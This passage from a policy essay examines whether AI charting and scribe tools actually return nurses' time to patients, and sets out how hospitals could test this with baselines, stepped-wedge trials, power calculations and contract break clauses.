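There is even less evidence about where the time goes for nurses. The American Hospital Association says that nurses at Mercy had "significant improvements in time at the bedside" with AI charting, but doesn't say how many minutes they gained. The best figure for charting itself, from Bon Secours Mercy Health, is a saving of 20.6 minutes per 12-hour shift, or 1.7 minutes an hour if spread evenly.

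Very little bedside work fits into 1.7 minutes. Helping a frail patient to the toilet might take ten minutes, and a nurse can't combine the few seconds saved on each entry into one longer block. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues, nurses completed 72 tasks an hour, so a saving of that size would hardly be noticeable.

Minutes saved on charting can add up over a shift. On a busy ward another task is nearly always waiting, so a nurse who finishes charting a minute early starts the next task a minute early. By the end of the shift she could have gained 20 minutes, but that time goes to whatever is next, which may be a late medicine, a call bell or a phone call to the pharmacy. Sitting with a frightened patient tends to come last, because nothing goes visibly wrong if the nurse doesn't do it. The hospital gets 20 minutes of useful work, but not necessarily the extra time with patients it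 advertised.

Where the saved time goes also depends on when the nurse does her charting. If she leaves most of it until the end of the shift, the minutes add up and she goes home earlier, which is good for her but gives patients no more of her time. If she charts at the bedside through the day, the saved time is more likely to reach patients but is much harder to see. A ward manager who wanted the time to go to something in particular would have to plan for it, for example by adding a round to help patients walk and assigning nurses to do it.

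Staffing affects nursing time per patient much more than charting tools do. On a hypothetical ward with 30 patients and six nurses working a 12-hour shift, each nurse has five patients and 144 minutes for each. If the hospital removes one nurse, the others have six patients each, and the time per patient falls to 120 minutes. A charting tool that saves each nurse 20.6 minutes returns about 3.4 minutes to each patient, or about a seventh of the 24 minutes lost.

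A ward that adds a nurse gains far more bedside time than one that buys the software, though at much greater cost. A hospital that buys the software and keeps its staffing the same should still gain a little time. The danger is that a manager who hears "hours of time per shift", as Tampa General's chief nursing executive put it, will staff the ward as though those hours existed.

### More capacity or lighter loads

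Managers have a serious argument for using saved time to see more patients. People on a waiting list also need care, and a doctor who gives each of her patients two more minutes doesn't help them. The British government wants the NHS to provide 40,000 more appointments a week, and GOSH DRIVE presents scribes as one way of coping with that demand. The government's 10 Year Health Plan, published in July 2025, also asks the NHS to raise productivity by 2% a year, meaning more treatment for the same money. A minute spent on a longer conversation or a proper lunch break doesn't count towards that target.

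Hospitals also have a financial reason to use the saved minutes for more visits. A hospital that pays for a scribe can show its finance director an extra visit more easily than the value of better eye contact. NHS England began promoting the tools nationally in January 2026 and says they will let clinicians focus on their patients instead of typing. When GOSH announced its results, the health minister Stephen Kinnock welcomed them as a way both to end hospital backlogs and to give clinicians more time with patients, but he did not say which should come first if the two conflict.

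Staff worry that extra patients will fill the time they save. A clinician in the London trial asked, "Are we going to be expected to have patient after patient after patient?" GOSH DRIVE reports the same concern from others, particularly in services for people with complex needs. The worry is reasonable because easy patients and short gaps give clinicians time to recover. If a scribe removes the typing and the freed time is filled with appointments, clinicians work the same hours but have a larger number of difficult conversations.

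Nurses' unions have taken the issue into contract disputes. In January 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three private hospital groups in New York City. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, wanted safe staffing, safeguards on the use of AI, and better pay and benefits. The staffing and AI demands are closely connected. Managers set staffing for many reasons, so a nurse can't easily prove that a charting tool led to her being given a sixth patient, but a contract that limits her to five protects her whatever the reason.

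California law already sets such a limit. Hospitals there must have at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, so they can't use the time a nurse saves to assign that nurse a sixth patient. But the law doesn't guarantee that patients gain that time, because a hospital could still cut care assistants and leave nurses to do more of the washing, feeding and lifting. Managers also object that fixed ratios can force them to close beds when they can't find enough nurses. If that happens, the ratio protects patients on the ward but makes others wait longer for a place.

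The strongest reason to keep the saved minutes at the bedside is that adding a patient affects the others more on a ward than in a clinic. An extra clinic visit gives another patient a whole appointment, and the doctor's other patients may lose nothing if the scribe has really shortened the work. An extra patient on a ward takes time from the others all day and night. Savings of around 20 minutes a shift from AI charting are too small to justify giving ward nurses more patients.

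### An earlier attempt to release time to care

The NHS has tried to return time to nurses before. In 2007, its Institute for Innovation and Improvement introduced *The Productive Ward: Releasing Time to Care*, a programme that borrowed methods from car manufacturing. The government later put £50 million into spreading it through English hospitals. Ward teams reorganised storerooms so that nurses didn't have to hunt for equipment, put up boards showing each patient's status, and redesigned routines such as handovers, meals and medicine rounds. To see whether this worked, an observer followed a nurse through a shift and recorded what she did minute by minute.

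The programme therefore had a stated aim of increasing direct care and a way for wards to measure it, both of which most AI projects lack. Many hospitals reported that nurses were spending a larger share of their time with patients. But these were mostly local before-and-after figures, often from a few shifts on wards that had volunteered, and staff knew what the observer hoped to see.

*The 10-year impact of a ward-level quality improvement intervention in acute hospitals* (Sarre, Maben and colleagues, 2019) found that some of the programme's physical changes had survived, such as better-organised storage and displays of ward data. Hospitals had little robust evidence on whether the programme had increased direct care or whether any increase had lasted. The wards' staff, managers and types of patients had changed over the ten years, so even a real gain would have been hard to detect.

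It is also harder to keep 20 minutes free than to keep a storeroom tidy. Misplaced dressings are easy to see, but it is easy to miss other work gradually filling the time meant for patients. AI charting has the same problem, and the software company's figures will still show a saving after the time has gone to other work.

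## How can an organisation find out whether a tool returned time?

A hospital can find out whether AI charting gave patients more of their nurses' time, but it needs a record of how nurses spent their shifts before the tool arrived, and some wards that still chart the old way for comparison. It can't get either once every ward has the tool.

The table gives a plan for an invented hospital. A group of care homes could follow the same steps, with homes in place of wards.

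| Step | The invented hospital's plan |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the time | Ten more minutes of direct care per nurse per shift, as an extra round to help patients walk |
| Baseline | Eight weeks of EHR logs on every ward, and 40 shifts timed by observers |
| Comparison group | Wards start in three waves, in random order |
| Who counts | All nurses and care assistants on the ward, whether or not they use the tool |
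| Added work | Minutes spent by night staff, trainers, the help desk and doctors |
| Errors and missed care | 200 filed entries a month checked against observers' notes, late medicines, call-bell waits |
| Result that ends the contract | Net saving reliably under six minutes a shift, or no extra walking rounds after six months |

### Deciding what the time is for

Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, report on the first phase of a national evaluation of AI scribes in the NHS. Most of the studies they reviewed went no further than counting the minutes saved. Without deliberate planning, they write, saved time often becomes "breathing space rather than measurable throughput". They recommend a logic model, which is a written account of the steps linking what an organisation buys to what it hopes will change.

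For the invented hospital, the chain would start with nurses dictating at the bedside. Flowsheet time would fall, the ward manager would add a walking round at 2 pm, and frail patients would walk more often. Writing down these steps shows where to look when the plan fails. If flowsheet time falls but patients don't walk more, the problem is probably the rota rather than the software.

City Health Care Partnership, an English provider of community services, sets aside the time gained from an AI scribe for staff education and training, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Patients get none of that time directly, but a manager can easily check whether the sessions took place.

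Jefferson Health's purpose for the time is much looser. Colleen Mallozzi, its chief nursing informatics officer, told Becker's, in an article copied on Awesome Capital, that nurses might use the time to be with patients, eat lunch, or recover for a moment after a patient dies. These are all good uses, and lunch may be what her nurses need most. But if every use counts, the hospital can't miss its goal and won't learn whether patients gained anything.

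Some of the benefit may come as money rather than time. Afshar and Baumann report that after the scribe trial in Wisconsin, the number of practitioners with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. A hospital that expects to save money this way should tell staff at the start, because they may otherwise expect to get time back.

### A baseline and a comparison group

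The baseline should cover several weeks, since one busy fortnight can make any later period look like an improvement. The hospital should also list the other software on each ward and note when any of it changes. Susan, the composite nurse in the report by Wells and Park, encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one night. If the hospital trims its flowsheet or replaces its staffing software in the month that AI charting arrives, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison will attribute the whole effect to the charting tool.

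Whole wards, rather than individual nurses, should start using the tool together, because nurses on a ward hand over to each other and finish each other's charting. A night nurse without the tool might spend her shift filling gaps left by a day nurse with it. Clinic practitioners mostly write their own notes, so Wisconsin's scribe trial could randomise individuals.

### A staggered start: the Wisconsin nursing trial

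The University of Wisconsin is testing AI charting with a design that other hospitals could copy. The software drafts flowsheet values from conversations between nurses and patients. Researchers randomly assign hospital units to start using it at week 8, 11 or 14, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*. They plan to include 250 registered nurses and nursing assistants in the trial, which is registered as NCT07456241.

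| Weeks | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Usual charting | Usual charting | Usual charting |
| 8–10 | AI charting | Usual charting | Usual charting |
| 11–13 | AI charting | AI charting | Usual charting |
| 14 onwards | AI charting | AI charting | AI charting |

This is a stepped-wedge trial, named after the staircase pattern of starting dates in the table. Every unit is measured before and after it gets the tool, and for six weeks some units have the tool while others don't. Suppose flowsheet time falls by 12 minutes a shift in Group 1 after week 8, and by four minutes over the same weeks in the other groups. Something else, such as a quieter summer, probably caused the four-minute fall, so the tool's estimated effect is eight minutes. A before-and-after study would have reported 12. Randomising the order also stops managers from starting with the keenest units.

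The main weakness is the short overlap. An earlier version of the plan, still listed in Power's *AI for Charting Fatigue*, had starts at weeks 8, 12 and 16, which would have given eight weeks of overlap. From week 14 no unit charts the old way, so any later comparison depends on assumptions about how charting time would have changed without the tool.

The overlap also comes while nurses are still learning to use the tool. When the last group starts, Group 1 will have used it for six weeks and Group 2 for three. In the German care homes, observers waited about eight weeks before timing nurses again. The Wisconsin trial will understate the time saved if nurses get faster with practice, and overstate it if they lose enthusiasm.

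The trial's outcomes are documentation time, workload and professional well-being, not time with patients. A good result would be the first randomised evidence that AI charting makes flowsheets quicker for ward nurses and assistants, but it would not show how they used the time saved. The trial's official title calls it "EHR-embedded", so the time outcome probably comes from EHR logs, which miss the talking and most of the silent reading. A hospital that copied the design could fill this gap by having observers time direct care on a sample of shifts in each group, before and after that group's starting date.

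The result may also overstate the time saved a little. Participants have to be willing to use the tool and complete the training, so the result may not apply to a ward where a third of the nurses would rather not use it. All the units are at one hospital, UW Health's East Madison Hospital, and a hospital with a longer or shorter flowsheet could save a different amount of time.

The trial started on 5 May 2026 and should finish in December, according to Tundra Space's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*. If the trial's weeks run from that date, the groups started in late June, mid-July and early August. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

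### How many nurses a fair test needs

A small pilot can miss a real saving or mistake chance for one, so the hospital should work out how many nurses it needs before it begins. Suppose it wants to detect a difference of 10 minutes in documentation time per shift between nurses with the tool and nurses without it. Assume that documentation time has a standard deviation of 24 minutes. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of finding one that does. The number of nurses in each group is then:

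n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² ÷ 10² ≈ 91

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power.

This calculation assumes that each nurse is a separate piece of evidence, but nurses on the same ward share patients, a manager and habits. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between wards. If it is 0.08 and ten nurses take part on each ward, the hospital has to multiply 91 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.08, or 1.72. That gives about 156 nurses in each group, or 16 wards with the tool and 16 without.

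Few hospitals have 32 similar wards, and adding more nurses from the same wards only partly makes up for having fewer wards. With these numbers, the hospital would need at least eight wards in each group however many nurses took part. Detecting a five-minute saving, half as large, would take four times as many nurses, or more than 600 in each group. A 20-minute saving, close to the Bon Secours Mercy figure, would need only about 39 in each group.

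Measuring each nurse on more shifts reduces the number of nurses needed. In the German homes, more than half of the variation came from the particular shift. If half of it did here, averaging ten shifts per nurse would cut the number of nurses needed in each group from 156 to about 115. Measuring that many shifts is cheap with logs but not with observers.

A stepped wedge helps more, because each participant also serves as their own comparison. Afshar and Baumann designed their scribe trial to detect a change in well-being of 0.44 standard deviations with 66 practitioners. A 10-minute change is about that size when the standard deviation is 24 minutes. By the same formula, a trial that surveyed two separate groups once would have needed about 222 people for the same power. A trial that switches whole wards to the tool, rather than individuals, would gain less, but it would still usually need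 fewer wards than a comparison of two fixed groups.

A single care home with a dozen nurses can't run a test like this. It can time the same nurses on several shifts before and after introducing the tool, which would reveal a large saving or loss, and otherwise rely on bigger trials. A company with 20 homes can introduce the tool in different homes at different times.

### Counting everyone, and everyone's work

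The main result should be the average for all staff on the wards that received the tool, including those who never opened it. At Jefferson, about 30% of nurses are hesitant, Mallozzi said. If they saved nothing and the other 70% saved 20 minutes a shift, the average saving would be 14 minutes per nurse. Jefferson plans to let nurses choose whether to use the tool once its pilot ends, so an average for users alone would be higher than the hospital's average. Results for heavy users can help show which tasks suit the tool. A buyer should not budget for an extrapolation from the best units, such as the 36.3 minutes that HealthExec reports from Bon Secours Mercy.

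An organisation needs to measure the work a tool adds for other people separately, because that work appears under different logins or in different departments. In Wisconsin's scribe pilot, for example, the team tried the scribe with 20 practitioners before the main trial and changed the template for their notes. The new template no longer pulled in the diagnoses that practitioners had entered for billing. The share of diagnosis codes that the notes supported fell from 79% to 35%, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), and recovered after the team redesigned the template and retrained users.

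The AI had not made the mistake, and measuring practitioners' time would not have revealed it. The team found it because professional coders were checking. Over the pilot, the coders worked 598 hours on reviews, or about 30 for each practitioner. Scribes later saved each practitioner 20 minutes a day in the trial, and at that rate it would take about 90 working days to make up those hours. Much of the review was one-off testing, and the team later used a language model to pick out the notes that most needed a coder. But a hospital that leaves out such hours will overstate the time it saves in the first year.

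### Errors and missed care

Time saved through worse records or skipped care isn't worth having, so the evaluation has to look for both. The record alone isn't enough evidence. To check accuracy, an observer should write down what the nurse found, and someone else should compare this with the entries she filed. Wisconsin used an AI judge to rate 7,966 scribe notes, which scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. An AI judge can rate thousands of notes, but its thoroughness scores are less reliable because models are poor at noticing omissions.

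Missed care is harder to measure, because AI charting changes what gets recorded. If nurses turn frail patients as often as before but chart more of the turns, care will appear to have improved. Care can also appear to have worsened if nurses start charting pressure sores that they used to leave out. The invented hospital therefore uses call-bell waits, which the bell system times automatically, and late medicines, which are recorded mainly by scanning the drug at the bedside. Falls matter more than either, but they are too rare to show a change on a few wards over a few months.

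Nurses can also report at the end of a shift which tasks they had to leave undone. These reports are subjective, but they are the only easy way to learn, for example, that nobody had time to sit with a frightened patient.

### Deciding what would end the contract

Before anyone sees the data, the hospital should agree on what result would end the contract. After a year of training, managers who championed the tool will find reasons to keep it.

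An organisation could start with the price. If a licence cost £30 per nurse per month, and a nurse on £25 an hour worked 13 shifts a month, the tool would have to save her about five and a half minutes a shift to cover its cost. The invented hospital rounds this up to six. This is only a minimum, because saved minutes don't turn into cash unless the hospital buys fewer hours. Paying for a tool that can't save six minutes a shift makes little sense unless the hospital wants it for another reason, such as relieving strain.

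The rule also has to allow for uncertainty. A trial that can just detect a 10-minute difference gives a result with a margin of about seven minutes either way. If the measured saving were 10 minutes, the true saving could plausibly be between three and 17, so the hospital wouldn't know whether the tool saves more than six. It could renew if the whole range lies above six minutes and cancel if the whole range lies below it. Otherwise it could extend the contract once, for a few months, and then decide using the best estimate. The contract needs a break clause at six or nine months, because a hospital committed for three years couldn't act on the result.

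An organisation should also choose its measure in advance. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that Wisconsin's scribe cut time on notes by 21 minutes and work outside scheduled hours by 30. Without the extreme observations, those savings were 20 and 11 minutes. UW Health announced that the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day. A hospital with a 25-minute threshold could have passed or failed the same tool, depending on which figure its board saw.

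### What existing schemes require

Wisconsin's published framework, which UW Health offers free to other hospitals, is the most complete of the real schemes. It covers who oversees the tool, how staff learn it, how coders check the records and how a dashboard tracks use, time in notes and after-hours work. But it measures time in the software, not how the saved time is used.

Jefferson has the largest target. The American Hospital Association's *Jefferson Health's AI strategy to reclaim time* describes a plan to reclaim over 10 million hours for more than 23,000 clinicians by 2028, so that they can focus more on patients. Jefferson's president, Baligh Yehia, said this means an hour a day for each of them. At 220 working days a year, Jefferson would reach the target in about two years. By April 2026, the average saving was 15 to 20 minutes a day. At that rate, Jefferson would need six to eight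 years, even if all 23,000 clinicians used the tools.

Jefferson checks its software logs with in-person observation, which is better than most hospitals manage, but its running total still seems high. It had counted 350,000 hours by April 2026, seven months after it announced the plan. At 15 to 20 minutes a day, between 7,000 and 9,300 clinicians would have had to save time on every working day since the announcement. Jefferson has only about 9,000 clinicians who aren't nurses, and nurses were just starting a pilot on three units. Jefferson may have started counting earlier, or the logs may credit more time than people saved. Either way, the target counts every hour saved, however it is used. The "up to 16.6%" cut in after-hours work that Bruce reports from Jefferson is a best result, not an average.

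NHS England sets more conditions than either, but few of them concern time. To join its national registry of scribes, suppliers must show evidence of real-world benefit in the care setting they propose to serve. That evidence can come in various formats, according to Stotles' *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, and need not include a comparison group. NHS England checks only that suppliers have completed the requirements. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers and leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation.

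NHS England tells buyers to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and suggests comparing reported figures with observed ones. It also limits pilots to four months, which is long enough for a six-week baseline and three waves starting three weeks apart, but leaves only about five weeks after the last wave starts.

NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that the health service's planning framework directs organisations to deploy ambient scribing "at pace", while guidance on evaluation and monitoring is due in 2026 or 2027. Many hospitals will therefore deploy it, and lose the chance to measure a baseline, before the guidance is published.

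NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for, could set a stricter test. NICE's *Real patients, real lives* describes one route for promising products that need more evidence and another for products ready for routine use. According to Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, NICE's recommendations depend on clinical and cost effectiveness. To judge cost, NICE would need a credible estimate of staff time and would have to put a value on some use of that time. But it does not appear to have published guidance on scribes or AI charting. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It covers topics such as governance, privacy, bias and safety reporting.

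| Scheme | How it measures time | Requires evidence of time returned? |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin scribe framework | EHR logs | No |
| Wisconsin nursing trial | Documentation time | No |
| Jefferson Health | Software logs, checked by observers | No, it counts hours saved |
| NHS England | Left to suppliers and buyers | No, only evidence of benefit |
| NICE | No scribe guidance found | No |
| Joint Commission | Not covered | No |

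### Is it too slow and too expensive?

Managers can fairly object that a trial takes most of a year, and its results may describe a version of the tool that is no longer in use. Microsoft updates the AI charting tool at Baptist Health every two to three months. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can change a scribe without notice, so staff may be using a different version in week 15 than in week 2.

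Updates during an evaluation are less of a problem than they seem, because hospitals subscribe to a changing product. An evaluation that spans three updates measures the average effect of the versions the hospital paid for. It can't predict the effect of the next update, so the Wisconsin team also tests for sudden shifts in use and documentation time over rolling two-week periods, and investigates any it finds. These checks are crude because they compare notes written with the scribe to notes written without it, and practitioners choose which visits to record. A hospital could do better if its contract required notice of major updates and it gave each one to half its wards first.

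The drawbacks of a staggered start are also small. Trainers can't be on every ward in the same week, so most hospitals introduce a tool in stages anyway. They would only have to choose the order at random and keep to it. In the Wisconsin nursing trial, the last group waits six weeks longer than the first. If the tool saves ten minutes a shift, a nurse in the last group who works three shifts a week loses three hours by waiting.

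Observers are the main expense. The German study needed about 770 hours of observation for 96 shifts, which at £25 an hour would cost roughly £19,000. That is a small part of what a hospital group pays for the software, but it could be more than a single care home pays for licences. Small providers have good reason to leave the full test to others, such as the multi-site evaluation that Shand and Morris describe as the next phase of the NHS work. That evaluation will examine whether scribes save time and whether the expected benefits appear in practice.

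### Nurses' part, and the risk of surveillance

Nurses should help choose the measures because they know which numbers are misleading. A ward nurse may know, for example, that charting is quick on a quiet Sunday, or that a colleague always finishes the fluid records. Hagland quotes Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise, who sees a need for both a nurse who understands the software and one who does the job in question. Jefferson put this into practice with a panel where staff in the pilot answered questions from about 400 nurse leaders. Staff said they felt they were "performing" for the AI, which no log would record.

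Wells and Park object that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error. An evaluation plan should say who is responsible before the first ward starts. Otherwise, nurses who fear blame will check every line and those who think the software is responsible may check none, either of which would distort the measured time saving.

The measurements can also become a threat to nurses. Logs show how long each nurse spent in the record, and a recording tool may capture her conversations. Goettl asks where those conversations are kept. The team running Wisconsin's scribe pilot calculated a minimum expected rate of use, 48% of notes, and used it to help decide who should hold a licence. That does little harm to a doctor who volunteered, but on a ward where the tool is compulsory, the same number could become a target for each nurse.

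Such figures can also be badly wrong. In one American hospital project, sensors tracked nurses at 32 beds and alerted them when nobody had seen a patient for more than an hour. The sensors recorded a nurse spending a total of about nine minutes with her patients in a 12-hour shift, but observers elsewhere have found that nurses spend more than a third of the shift with patients.

Surveillance would make the evaluation less accurate and nurses' working lives worse. A nurse who knows her manager can see how long she spends on flowsheets has a reason to file drafts unread, or to write things on paper and enter them later, quickly and in one go. The log would then show a time saving that the tool hadn't produced.

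The hospital can avoid most of this by agreeing in writing, with the nurses' union where there is one, that nobody will use the data for discipline, appraisal or staffing cuts. The analysts need each nurse's figures, under a code number, to compare her with herself, but her manager needs only the ward average.
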